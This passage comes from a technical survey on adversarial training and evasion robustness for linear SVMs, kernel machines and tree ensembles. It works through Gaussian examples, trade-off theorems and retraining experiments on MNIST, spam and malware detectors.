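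The abstract of *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) leaves out the shared budget and describes an attacker who moves points within a ball of fixed radius, although the formulas later in the thesis give the budget correctly. With 1,000 training points, giving each its own budget of $c$ allows a total change of 1,000$c$ instead of $c$. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic because they allow the worst disturbance to strike many points at once. That is reasonable for random noise, but an evasion attacker can choose the worst change for every input they submit, so separate budgets describe the threat better. An ordinary linear SVM therefore has some built-in protection against L2 changes, but much less than adversarial training would require if many points lay within the attacker's reach.

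### A worked example

A small example shows what adversarial training does to the weights. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general form of the data model used here. Two classes are equally common, and feature $j$ has a mean of $+\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose one strong feature has $\mu_j = 1$ and a hundred weak features each have $\mu_j = 0.1$.

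With no offset $b$, the margin has a mean of $w \cdot \mu$ and a standard deviation of $\|w\|_2$, and an L-infinity attack lowers the mean by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu - \epsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Without an attacker, the best weights are $w = \mu$. A single weak feature classifies only 54% of inputs correctly, but all 100 weak features together reach 84.1%, the same as the strong feature alone. All 101 features reach 92.1%. The strong feature contributes 1 to the mean margin of 2, and the weak features together contribute the other 1. An attacker with an epsilon of 0.1 reduces the strong feature's contribution by 0.1 and the weak features' combined contribution to zero, so accuracy drops to 73.8%. At an epsilon of 0.2, the weak features point to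 the wrong class on average, and accuracy drops to 44.4%, which is worse than guessing.

With non-negative weights, the numerator is $\sum_j w_j(\mu_j - \epsilon)$, so finding the best weights against this attacker is like ordinary classification with every mean reduced by $\epsilon$. The best weight for each feature is proportional to $\mu_j - \epsilon$, or zero if that is negative. This operation, called soft thresholding, gives the optimal linear classifier that Dobriban and colleagues derived. With unlimited data, adversarial training on the hinge loss finds the same direction, because among weight vectors of a given length, the average loss is lowest when the mean margin is highest.

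| Training epsilon | Clean accuracy | Test epsilon 0.05 | Test epsilon 0.1 | Test epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 44.4% |
| 0.05 | 91.2% | 85.8% | 78.7% | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 78.8% |

Training at an epsilon of 0.05 halves the weak features' weights but hardly changes the strong feature's. This gives the best linear classifier at a test epsilon of 0.05. At a test epsilon of 0.2, its accuracy falls to 59.6%, 19 points below that of the classifier trained at 0.1, because the attacker can reverse the weak features it still uses. Protection can therefore fade beyond the training epsilon even in a linear classifier.

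Bhagoji and colleagues' claim that effectiveness falls beyond the training epsilon holds here for some measures but not all. Robust accuracy falls and the gap to the best possible classifier widens, but the gain over having no defence grows over a wide range of budgets. The classifier trained at 0.05 leads the standard one by only 1 point at its training epsilon, by 15 points at 0.2 and by about 20 at 0.3. The lead shrinks only after that, as both classifiers approach zero robust accuracy.

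Training at 0.1 removes the weak features. Any training epsilon from 0.1 up to just below 1 gives the same classifier, so it is the best linear classifier for every test budget in that range. Its accuracy falls from 81.6% to 78.8% as the test budget rises from 0.1 to 0.2, only because the attacker weakens the strong feature. How fast protection fades therefore depends on whether the trained classifier still uses features that a stronger attacker can reverse.

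If the training epsilon exceeds every feature mean, soft thresholding sets all the weights to zero, which leaves no useful classifier. Gradient descent does not always reach this solution. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that some linear classifiers trained with an epsilon above the feature means reached perfect accuracy on unaltered test data, even though the attacked training inputs looked entirely mislabelled. With the hinge loss, the average weight oscillated around the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. High accuracy became less likely as epsilon grew, and on images with ten classes, an epsilon of 127/255 reduced accuracy to chance.

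### No gain against L2 attacks

Under an L2 attack on the same data, the dual norm is also L2, and robust accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu - \epsilon\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_2}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\|w\|_2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The attack moves each input a distance epsilon straight towards the boundary, so it reduces the margin by epsilon whatever the weights are. The best direction is therefore $w = \mu$ at every budget, and robust accuracy is $\Phi(1.41 - \epsilon)$, which is 82.0% at an epsilon of 0.5 and 66.1% at an epsilon of 1.

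L2 adversarial training thus cannot improve the standard classifier here, because that classifier is already optimal. It also leaves robustness to L-infinity attacks unchanged, at 73.8% for an epsilon of 0.1. L-infinity training raises that figure to 81.6% on the same data with the same kind of classifier, so the benefit of adversarial training depends on the norm as well as on capacity.

Dobriban and colleagues proved that for two Gaussian classes like these, no classifier, including a deep network, is more robust to L2 attacks than the best linear one. They also showed, for data with a single feature, that a classifier with nearly optimal robustness must have a nearly linear boundary. They note that Bhagoji and others had earlier proved linear classifiers optimal for balanced Gaussian classes under a wide family of attacks, including L-infinity attacks. When the features are correlated,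 with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best standard weights become $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) reports that the best adversarial classifier is still linear. The later discussion of theorems on network size covers data models in which nonlinear classifiers do better.

If one class is rarer than the other, L2 adversarial training changes only the classifier's threshold. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, 20% of inputs belong to the positive class, $\|\mu\|_2$ is 1 and epsilon is 0.5. The standard classifier predicts "positive" when $x \cdot \mu$ exceeds 0.69. The attack brings the classes closer together, which makes the input less informative and the class frequencies more important, and this raises the robust classifier's threshold to 1.39. Because the two thresholds differ, no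 single threshold is best for both clean and robust accuracy.

### The trade-off with clean accuracy

In the worked example, L-infinity training at 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by 8 points but raises robust accuracy by about 8 points at a test epsilon of 0.1 and 34 points at 0.2. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used data with the same contrast between strong and weak features to prove that such a loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable.

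In their model, one feature equals the correct label, +1 or −1, with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise. Another $d$ features each have a mean of $\eta$ times the label and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.04, each of these features is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with an epsilon of 0.08, which is tiny compared with the noise in each feature, can shift every mean from 0.04 to −0.04 times the label, so that the sign of the average is wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

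Tsipras and colleagues proved that when epsilon is at least $2\eta$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is an error rate, has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.95$, this limit is 19 times $\delta$. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can err on at most a fifth of those. When the strong and weak features disagree in this way, its prediction must therefore match the weak features at least 80% of the time. An attacker can create the same disagreement on the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features. The classifier will then be right on at most 20% of those inputs, which limits its robust accuracy to about 19%.

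The limit applies to every classifier, including a large neural network with unlimited training data, but it relies on the strong feature being imperfect. If a feature that the attacker cannot reverse always gave the correct label, one classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes no such classifier exists, and argued that nobody has shown people to be perfectly accurate and robust on standard image sets. The trade-off also depends on the norm, since the balanced example above has no trade-off under L2 attacks.

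A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers linear SVMs. If $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, a soft-margin SVM with unit-length weights has clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1% against an attacker with an epsilon of at least $2\eta$. Training the same SVM on the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of $p$ on both clean and attacked inputs, for any epsilon below 1. With $p = 0.95$, adversarial training raises robust accuracy from under 1% to 95%. Bhagoji and colleagues' finding that retraining barely helps linear SVMs therefore does not hold for all linear SVMs. Where experiments on real SVMs do find little benefit, the linear decision boundary alone does not explain it.

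Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Tsipras and colleagues also obtained a robust classifier by ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Harm when training data are scarce

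The worked example assumed that training could find the true means. With few examples, adversarial training can make a linear classifier less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for data in which the first feature equals $+r/2$ in one class and $-r/2$ in the other, and the remaining $d-1$ features are pure noise. They considered a "directed attack", which changes only the first feature, by less than $r/2$, so that its sign still gives the correct label.

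If the number of training examples $n$ is below $d - 1$, the robust error of the widest-margin classifier is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r/2 - \epsilon_{\text{train}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right)$$

where $\tilde\varphi$ is a positive random quantity that depends on the noise and the test epsilon. The error rises steadily with the training epsilon, and this is true whatever the test epsilon, including zero. For an illustration, take $r = 12$, noise with a standard deviation of 1, 1,000 features and 50 examples, and set $\tilde\varphi$ to the middle of the range in which the theorem places it. At a test epsilon of 4.5, the robust error is then about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training at the same epsilon.

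Attacking the training data moves the two classes closer together along the informative feature. With so few examples in so many dimensions, the points are also far apart in the noise features, so a boundary can use chance differences there to separate them. The widest-margin boundary therefore relies more on the noise features. Its weight on the informative feature is proportional to $r - 2\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, while its weight on the noise features does not shrink in the same way. The new classifier is less sensitive to the attack because it relies less on the attacked feature, but it makes so many more mistakes on clean inputs that the total error rises.

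Clarysse and colleagues extended the theorem to L1 attacks with an epsilon below $r/2$. The dual norm may explain why the theorem extends to these attacks. An L1 attacker lowers the margin by epsilon times the largest absolute weight, so training against that attacker penalises reliance on one strong feature. L-infinity training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which had the opposite effect in the worked example by removing the weak features. The theorem does not cover L-infinity attacks.

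Image experiments showed the same pattern for attacks that hide information about the object. Clarysse and colleagues trained a network to tell water birds from land birds and let the attacker brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training did harm with 20 images and helped with 50. When the attack covered part of a CIFAR-10 image with small black squares, searching more thoroughly for the worst position during training increased the harm. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a weak training attack causes the failure. More data removed the problem, but early stopping did not.

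More training data can, however, worsen performance on clean inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes, with an L-infinity attacker, weights of limited size and a loss equal to minus the margin. They proved that each additional training example lowers the expected loss on clean inputs when the training epsilon is small compared with every feature's mean, but that additional examples eventually raise this loss when epsilon is at least as large as the largest mean.

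Adversarial training compares each feature's average in the training data with epsilon. If the average is larger in absolute value, the weight takes its maximum size, with the sign of the average. Otherwise the weight is zero. Consider a single feature with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the values that Min and colleagues used in a simulation, and a training epsilon of 1.2. With four examples, the average often exceeds 1.2 by chance, and the expected weight works out at 41% of its maximum. With 100 examples, the average is usually close to 1, and the expected weight falls to 16%. With 1,000 it is almost zero. With more data, training therefore discards a useful feature more reliably. This is the right decision for a designer who expects attacks of that size, since the attacker could reverse the feature. The result shows that training for robustness can reduce clean performance,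 but it does not show that robustness itself gets worse.

### Choosing a penalty for the weights

To study cases between unlimited and very scarce data, theorists often let the number of examples and the number of features grow together at a fixed ratio. Accuracy then converges to a value they can calculate. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) calculated clean and robust accuracy this way for many losses and kinds of correlated features, but left open the best trade-off between the two at a given ratio.

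Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, used the same approach to ask which norm to use for a penalty outside the loss, like the one in an SVM. They assumed Gaussian inputs and labels from a noisy linear rule, and tuned the strength of each penalty. With no attacker, the L2 penalty was best. As the attacker's L-infinity budget grew, the best norm moved smoothly from L2 through intermediate norms towards L1. The advantage of L1 was clearest when the budget was large and there were few examples relative to features.

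They explain this by splitting robust error into ordinary mistakes and correctly classified inputs that lie within the attacker's reach. With very few examples, the number of inputs within reach fell towards zero under the L1 penalty but not under the L2 or L3 penalties. They also derived an upper limit on the gap between robust error in training and on new data, and the part of this limit that grows with epsilon depends on the dual norm of the weights. The SVM's usual L2 penalty is therefore a poor match for L-infinity attacks when data are scarce, even with adversarial training. Changing the penalty may help without any increase in capacity.

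### Solving the training problem

The exact formula also makes training faster. Training on FGSM examples works for a linear model, but the gradient jumps wherever the L1 norm has a kink, which slows progress. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kinks by replacing the norm with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the norm. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest values that meet this requirement.

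After $k$ steps, the guaranteed error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the FGSM approach, $1/k$ for the new method and $1/k^2$ for an accelerated version. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many steps with FGSM, 10 times as many with the new method and just over 3 times as many with the accelerated one. Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote a solver for regression (predicting a number) and tried it on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. It finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. The model explained 35% of the variation in a plant trait, about the same as the 38% explained by Lasso, a standard method that penalises the L1 norm of the weights. Both percentages are for unaltered data, where adversarial training is used to avoid overfitting.

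The size of the training steps matters more than in ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) analysed gradient descent on the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, when some linear boundary classifies the training data correctly under every L-infinity attack. Earlier work had shown that the weights approach the direction with the widest margin under attack, but only for step sizes exponentially small in the number of features. Feng and Paudice proved that this convergence holds for any constant step size.

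One of their examples has two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and a training epsilon of 0.25. Without an attacker, the widest-margin direction gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. Under attack, it gives the second feature no weight, because the attacker can reduce that feature to zero in the first point. This is the same kind of selection as soft thresholding. However, training converges to the final direction extremely slowly. After $t$ steps, the distance from it shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The two-point example shows that no better general rate is possible.

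The loss behaves less predictably. In ordinary logistic regression with large steps, the loss may go up and down at first but eventually only falls, and the large steps can speed up training. Feng and Paudice proved that neither is guaranteed in adversarial training. For any training epsilon and any number of steps, they constructed a data set on which the loss would still be above a fixed positive level after that many steps, and would rise infinitely often if training continued. The loss does eventually approach zero on each data set that meets their condition, but no fixed number of steps is enough to bring it close to zero on all of them. A designer who stops early may therefore have a linear classifier far from the one that the exact formula describes.

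For L2 attacks, Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived equations that predict the whole course of training when there are many features and each step uses one new example. The clearest results are for linear regression with squared error. If the prediction error on an example is $e$, the worst L2 attack raises the loss from $e^2$ to

$$(|e| + \epsilon\|w\|_2)^2 = e^2 + 2\epsilon|e|\|w\|_2 + \epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

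The last term is a ridge penalty, the squared L2 penalty that an SVM also uses. The middle term makes the penalty's effective strength depend on the current error. Sabelli showed that, up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in ordinary training with an adaptive ridge penalty and an adaptive learning rate. If training converges, the final weights are those of an ordinary ridge regression with a particular penalty strength. A designer who knew that penalty strength could reach the same weights without generating adversarial examples. Unlike in ordinary regression without noise, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the optimum.

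## Retraining experiments on SVMs and other shallow classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues proved that exact adversarial training can make a linear SVM far more robust on suitable data. But Bhagoji and colleagues gained almost no robustness when they retrained a linear SVM on MNIST in 2017. They trained it by gradient descent, periodically adding adversarial examples with a chosen perturbation size to the training set, and attributed the poor result to the SVM's low capacity.

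A weak test attack cannot have distorted this result, because they used the strongest possible L2 attack. The SVM computes a score $g_t(x)$ for each digit $t$, with weights $w_t$. To make it prefer a wrong digit $t$ to the correct digit $y$, an attacker must move the image a distance of at least

$$\frac{g_y(x) - g_t(x)}{\|w_y - w_t\|_2}$$

The attacker calculates this distance for all nine wrong digits and moves the image straight towards the nearest boundary.

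### A more robust linear classifier for the same data

The main defence in the same paper casts doubt on the capacity explanation. Bhagoji and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 80 directions, out of 784, in which the training images vary most, and trained a linear SVM using only those directions.

The attacker needed an L2 budget of 0.95 to make this classifier misclassify half the test images, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary SVM. Clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.64%. At a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99% of images against the ordinary SVM and on about 20% against this classifier, even though the attacker accounted for the projection.

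Projecting an image and then applying a linear score is the same as applying a different linear score to the original image, so the ordinary SVM could have represented the more robust classifier. The projected classifier even has less capacity, with 80 weights and an offset for each digit, or 810 parameters instead of 7,850. Since a linear classifier with almost six times the robustness existed, low capacity cannot explain why retraining brought almost no gain.

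The projection helps because it removes directions along which the images vary little. The SVM needs a large weight for such a direction to affect its score, and an attacker can then change the score a great deal with a small movement in that direction. Bhagoji and colleagues plotted the SVM's weights and found that many of the largest were on low-variance directions.

In an invented example with two features, the first has a mean of +2 or −2, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of +0.05 or −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Without an attacker, the best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 2 and 20.

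| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 test epsilon 0.2 | L2 test epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, weights 2 and 20 | 98.7% | 66.9% | 1.2% |
| First feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 93.3% |

Dropping the second feature lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point but prevents an almost total failure at an epsilon of 0.5. L2 adversarial training could not improve on the ordinary classifier in the previous section's example, where every feature had the same amount of noise. When the noise differs between directions, as it does in MNIST, a more robust linear classifier can exist even for L2 attacks.

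Exact adversarial training should find such a classifier. With two classes, the training problem is convex and the projected classifier is a possible solution, so exact training would achieve a robust loss at least as low on the training data. This does not guarantee better robust accuracy, because a lower loss can come with more errors, and the argument assumes two classes while MNIST has ten. But it suggests that the problem lay in how Bhagoji and colleagues retrained the SVM, not in what a linear classifier can represent.

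### Objections to the projection defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, concluded that the projection defence is not secure against white-box attacks. They trained 26 networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, each on a different number of principal components. The most robust used 25 components, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as those needed to fool the network that used all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, was more accurate and more robust without any defence. When they trained a convolutional network on images that had been projected and converted back into pixels, the projection brought no gain.

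These are strong objections to using the projection to protect neural networks, but they do not affect the comparison between linear classifiers. Carlini and Wagner did not test an SVM, and the attack is already exact for an SVM.

They also warned against relying on MNIST alone, because it has unusual features, such as border pixels that are almost always black. Bhagoji and colleagues' results on their second data set suggest that MNIST may be especially favourable. They trained an SVM to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone sensor readings. Keeping 70 components raised the budget needed for 90% misclassification only from 0.65 to 0.93, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

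Studies disagree about whether feature selection, which discards individual features instead of directions, makes classifiers more or less robust. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) attributes much of the disagreement to measurement. Earlier studies compared the total change that an attack needed and found that classifiers with fewer features were easier to fool. Bao and colleagues measured the change relative to the number of features and found the opposite for linear classifiers. This adjustment doesn't affect what an attacker limited to a fixed total change can do, so the total better measures security against such an attacker. The projected SVM was more robust even by this stricter measure.

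### A retraining method that worked

Li and colleagues had reported much better results from retraining a year before Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a method called RAD that works with any classifier and any attack. Only malicious examples, such as spam, are attacked:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
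2. Attack the classifier with every malicious training example.
3. Add each new adversarial example to the training set, labelled as malicious.
4. Train again on the enlarged set, and repeat until the attack produces nothing new.

In their experiments this usually took 5 to 20 rounds. They proved that if the process stops, the final training loss is an upper bound on the classifier's loss under attack on the training data. By then, the training set contains the best attack on the final classifier for every malicious example. The training loss also includes the original malicious examples and attacks from earlier rounds, which cannot lower the total. The proof therefore requires the designer to keep every adversarial example at full weight.

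The retraining process is certain to stop only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The guarantee also requires the attack used in training to be the best one available and to give a unique answer, but finding the best attack on a complicated classifier can take an impractical amount of computation. Li and colleagues therefore used a local search that improves one feature at a time. For a linear classifier with continuous features and the smooth, convex costs they assumed, this search finds the exact optimum. For other classifiers, they restarted it from several random points and proved a weaker guarantee that holds with high probability.

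RAD was tested on logistic regression, a linear SVM and a network with three hidden layers, using MNIST and Enron emails. After retraining, all three classifiers kept high accuracy under attack, however small the attacker's penalty for changing an input. Performance on unaltered inputs was never significantly worse and sometimes improved. In a smaller test with 30 features, RAD did nearly as well as a method that directly minimises the loss under attack but cannot handle many more features.

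The retrained SVM also did better against human attackers. In an earlier experiment, volunteers had tried to rewrite ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter. The researchers who ran it also used machine learning to model the volunteers' behaviour. Li and colleagues used this model as the attack in RAD and tested the retrained filter on the emails the volunteers had written. The retrained filter caught more of these emails than the ordinary filter did, although the volunteers were much less effective than the automated attacks.

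### Retraining nonlinear classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling*, Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling (2020) tested retraining on an SVM with a curved boundary. The SVM used 54 eye-movement measurements to tell whether someone was reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. They attacked it with a version of FGSM that enlarges an L2 change until the classifier makes a mistake or the change reaches a limit. They then attacked 10% or 50% of the training examples, added the altered examples to the training data and trained a new SVM.

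The table gives accuracy under fresh attacks on each SVM. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Attacker's goal | No retraining | 10% added | 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 24% | 46% | 56% |
| Comic classified as newspaper | 8% | 30% | 53% |
| Comic classified as textbook | 3% | 1% | 16% |
| Newspaper classified as comic | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Newspaper classified as textbook | 40% | 41% | 49% |
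| Textbook classified as comic | 2% | 66% | 68% |
| Textbook classified as newspaper | 0% | 5% | 7% |

Retraining more than doubled accuracy against untargeted attacks, while clean accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. Some targeted attacks still succeeded every time, though sometimes they needed larger changes to do so. To make newspaper reading look like comic reading, the attack had to change an example by 16.7 on average after retraining with 50% added, up from 8.9. Unaltered newspaper examples were 5.4 apart on average, so 16.7 was no longer a small change.

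This result is weaker evidence than the 2017 experiment in two respects. The attack relies on a gradient that may be misleading near a curved boundary, so a stronger attack might have succeeded more often. The SVM was also nonlinear, so its success is little evidence of whether retraining can help a linear one.

Retraining also worked for ensembles of decision trees, another kind of shallow classifier. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Boosting builds many trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it, while a random forest combines trees built independently. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found both kinds of ensemble extremely easy to fool on a digit recognition task. Because tree scores have no useful gradient, the researchers used an integer program to find the nearest evading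 input exactly. They also developed a faster approximate attack.

They then added evading examples to the training data before each round of boosting. This made the boosted trees more robust without reducing their accuracy. A large ensemble can represent complicated boundaries, so this result is consistent with the claim that adversarial training needs capacity. However, boosting keeps the earlier trees when it adds a new one, so each round corrects the existing classifier instead of replacing it.

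### Why alternating retraining may never settle

Balcan and colleagues proved that alternating retraining of a linear SVM under L-infinity attacks may never converge. In each round, the attacker makes the best attack on the current SVM, and the designer then trains a new SVM on the attacked data alone.

A weak feature might have a mean of +0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, with an epsilon of 0.2. The first SVM gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker lowers its mean in the positive class to −0.1. On the attacked data, the feature is correlated with the opposite class, so the next SVM gives it a negative weight. The attacker then raises the positive-class mean from its original +0.1 to +0.3, and the following SVM gives the feature a positive weight again. The weight keeps changing sign, and every SVM that uses the feature is vulnerable to the next attack.

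Balcan and colleagues proved that this happens to every feature whose mean is smaller than epsilon. If there are enough such features and the SVM's penalty on large weights is strong enough, the weights never converge. The contest does have a stable solution, in which the attacker moves each weak feature's mean to exactly zero and the SVM gives those features zero weight. The exact training objective from the previous section also gives them zero weight, because it accounts for the attacker's response to any weights the designer chooses.

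One experiment compared alternating retraining with exact training on artificial data that had one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features. Alternating retraining produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Exact training gave about 70% for both.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST with an L-infinity epsilon of 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating retraining and about 80% with exact training. At an epsilon of 96/255, the figures were 0% and about 50%. The classifiers had the same capacity and faced the same attack, so the difference in accuracy came from the training method alone.

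The gap depended on how far the designer adjusted the classifier in each round. Balcan and colleagues normally took five gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the two methods gave similar results, but with two steps the robust accuracy of alternating retraining fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20. Mądry and colleagues' method also takes just one step before generating new attacks, so the network never fully adapts to old ones. This may be one reason why the method works on neural networks.

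### Other explanations for the 2017 result

This kind of cycling is the best-tested way that retraining can fail in a linear classifier, but nobody has shown that it caused Bhagoji and colleagues' result. They used L2 attacks, and they added adversarial examples to the training set without removing the old examples. In the example above, training on both the unaltered data and the first attack would give the weak feature an average of zero, so the classifier would have no reason to use it. Keeping old attacks may therefore prevent cycling, which could help explain why Li and colleagues' method worked. If so, cycling is less likely to explain the 2017 result, unless the added examples had too little influence.

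The SVM's usual penalty gave it at most weak protection against L2 attacks, so it probably doesn't explain why retraining added little. A budget of just 0.16 fooled the ordinary SVM on half the test images, and the projected classifier's results show plenty of room for improvement under the same norm.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues may come more from how the two groups measured success. Bhagoji and colleagues tested images of every digit and counted how many the attacker could change successfully within a fixed budget. Li and colleagues attacked only malicious inputs, and their attacker incurred a penalty for every change and left the input alone if the penalty outweighed the benefit of evasion. Once retraining pushes the penalty slightly above the benefit, this attacker gives up and accuracy returns to its normal level, whereas an attacker with a fixed budget would keep trying.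 The same improvement could therefore look complete by one measure and small by the other, but neither group tested a retrained SVM both ways.

The data are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both groups used MNIST, although their classification tasks differed. In one of Li and colleagues' multi-class tests, for example, the attacker could only turn 1s and 4s into 2s and 7s. An approximate attack cannot explain their success with linear classifiers either, since their search was exact for continuous features.

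Training may also have stopped too early. Feng and Paudice proved that the weights of an adversarially trained linear classifier can converge extremely slowly under gradient descent, though they studied a different loss and L-infinity attacks. Training a two-class SVM on the exact L2 objective, with the same data and test attack, would help distinguish these explanations. The closest experiment to this is Balcan and colleagues' on MNIST, where the exact objective greatly improved a linear classifier.

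### Penalties matched to the attack

Linear SVMs can also become more robust without adversarial examples if the penalty on the weights suits the attack. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) based the penalty on the dual of the norm that measures the attack. Against an L1 attacker, who prefers to change a few features by a large amount, this means penalising the largest absolute weight. The SVM then tends to spread its weight evenly across many features, so no single change has much effect.

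They compared this SVM with others on spam, represented by 200 words, and malicious PDF files, represented by 114 keyword counts. The attacker could add or remove words in the spam but only add keywords to the PDFs. On both tasks, performance fell most slowly for the SVM with the matched penalty. On MNIST, the standard SVM did better against L2 attacks, which match its penalty.

Even weights have a practical disadvantage, since a classifier that uses every feature takes more time and memory to run. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise:

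$$(1 - \rho)\|w\|_1 + \rho\|w\|_\infty$$

The L1 term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the L-infinity term keeps the rest similar in size. A larger $\rho$ gives more security but leaves fewer weights at zero. The resulting SVM used far fewer features and was still reasonably robust.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied a related idea to Drebin, which detects Android malware on the phone. The paper limits the size of each weight in the SVM, so an attacker has to change more features to disguise an app. In 2016, Russu and colleagues had proposed penalties meant to make SVMs more secure. Biggio and Roli, whose group did much of this work, report that penalties based on the theory of Xu and colleagues significantly outperform earlier rules of thumb for evening out the weights.

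### Kernel machines

An SVM can have a curved boundary if it uses a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Its score is a weighted sum of the input's similarity to each training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

This is equivalent to converting each input into a much longer, possibly infinite, list of features and applying a linear classifier to that list. Such a model can represent far more complicated functions than a linear SVM, but the most damaging change to its input no longer has a simple formula.

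Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoided this difficulty by letting the attacker change the converted features directly. With squared error, the worst loss for an example with target value $y$ is then

$$(|y - f(x)| + \delta\|f\|)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's budget in the converted features and $\|f\|$ measures the size of the model's weights on them. This has the same form as the exact loss for L2 attacks on linear regression. The training problem is convex, and they solve it by repeatedly fitting a standard kernel regression with new weights on the training examples.

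They proved that this loss is at least as large as the worst loss from real input changes that move the converted features by no more than $\delta$. A model with a low training loss therefore has some guaranteed robustness on the training data. The guarantee may be too cautious, because many changes to the converted features do not correspond to any real input. Their method predicts numbers rather than classes, so it does not directly show how well a kernel SVM would classify attacked images.

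Bhagoji later co-authored a much larger comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). It tested kernel classifiers and neural networks on five image data sets, using AutoAttack and a gradient-free attack. Without adversarial training, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than the neural networks as the test epsilon grew. The difference reached 40 percentage points in some tasks with many categories and 70 points in some with two, at similar clean accuracy.

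On some data sets, kernel classifiers with no adversarial training were about as robust as neural networks that had it. On FashionMNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing, Yadav and colleagues took 388 images that every model classified correctly and estimated the smallest L-infinity change that would fool each model. The median change was larger for a kernel version of logistic regression than for two neural networks adversarially trained at 8/255. Adversarial training made the kernel classifier even more robust. But its advantage over adversarially trained networks did not hold on every data set or at every training epsilon.

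Their adversarial training is an approximation that gives a convex problem for two classes, as in the linear case, but not for more than two.

Earlier studies of kernel SVMs had reached less favourable conclusions. Yadav and colleagues cite one that found both linear and Gaussian-kernel SVMs vulnerable, and another that made Gaussian SVMs much more robust by carefully adjusting the kernel's smoothness. Yadav and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel was robust when properly tuned, and so was the Laplacian kernel, which measures similarity differently. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in robustness because they compare inputs differently.

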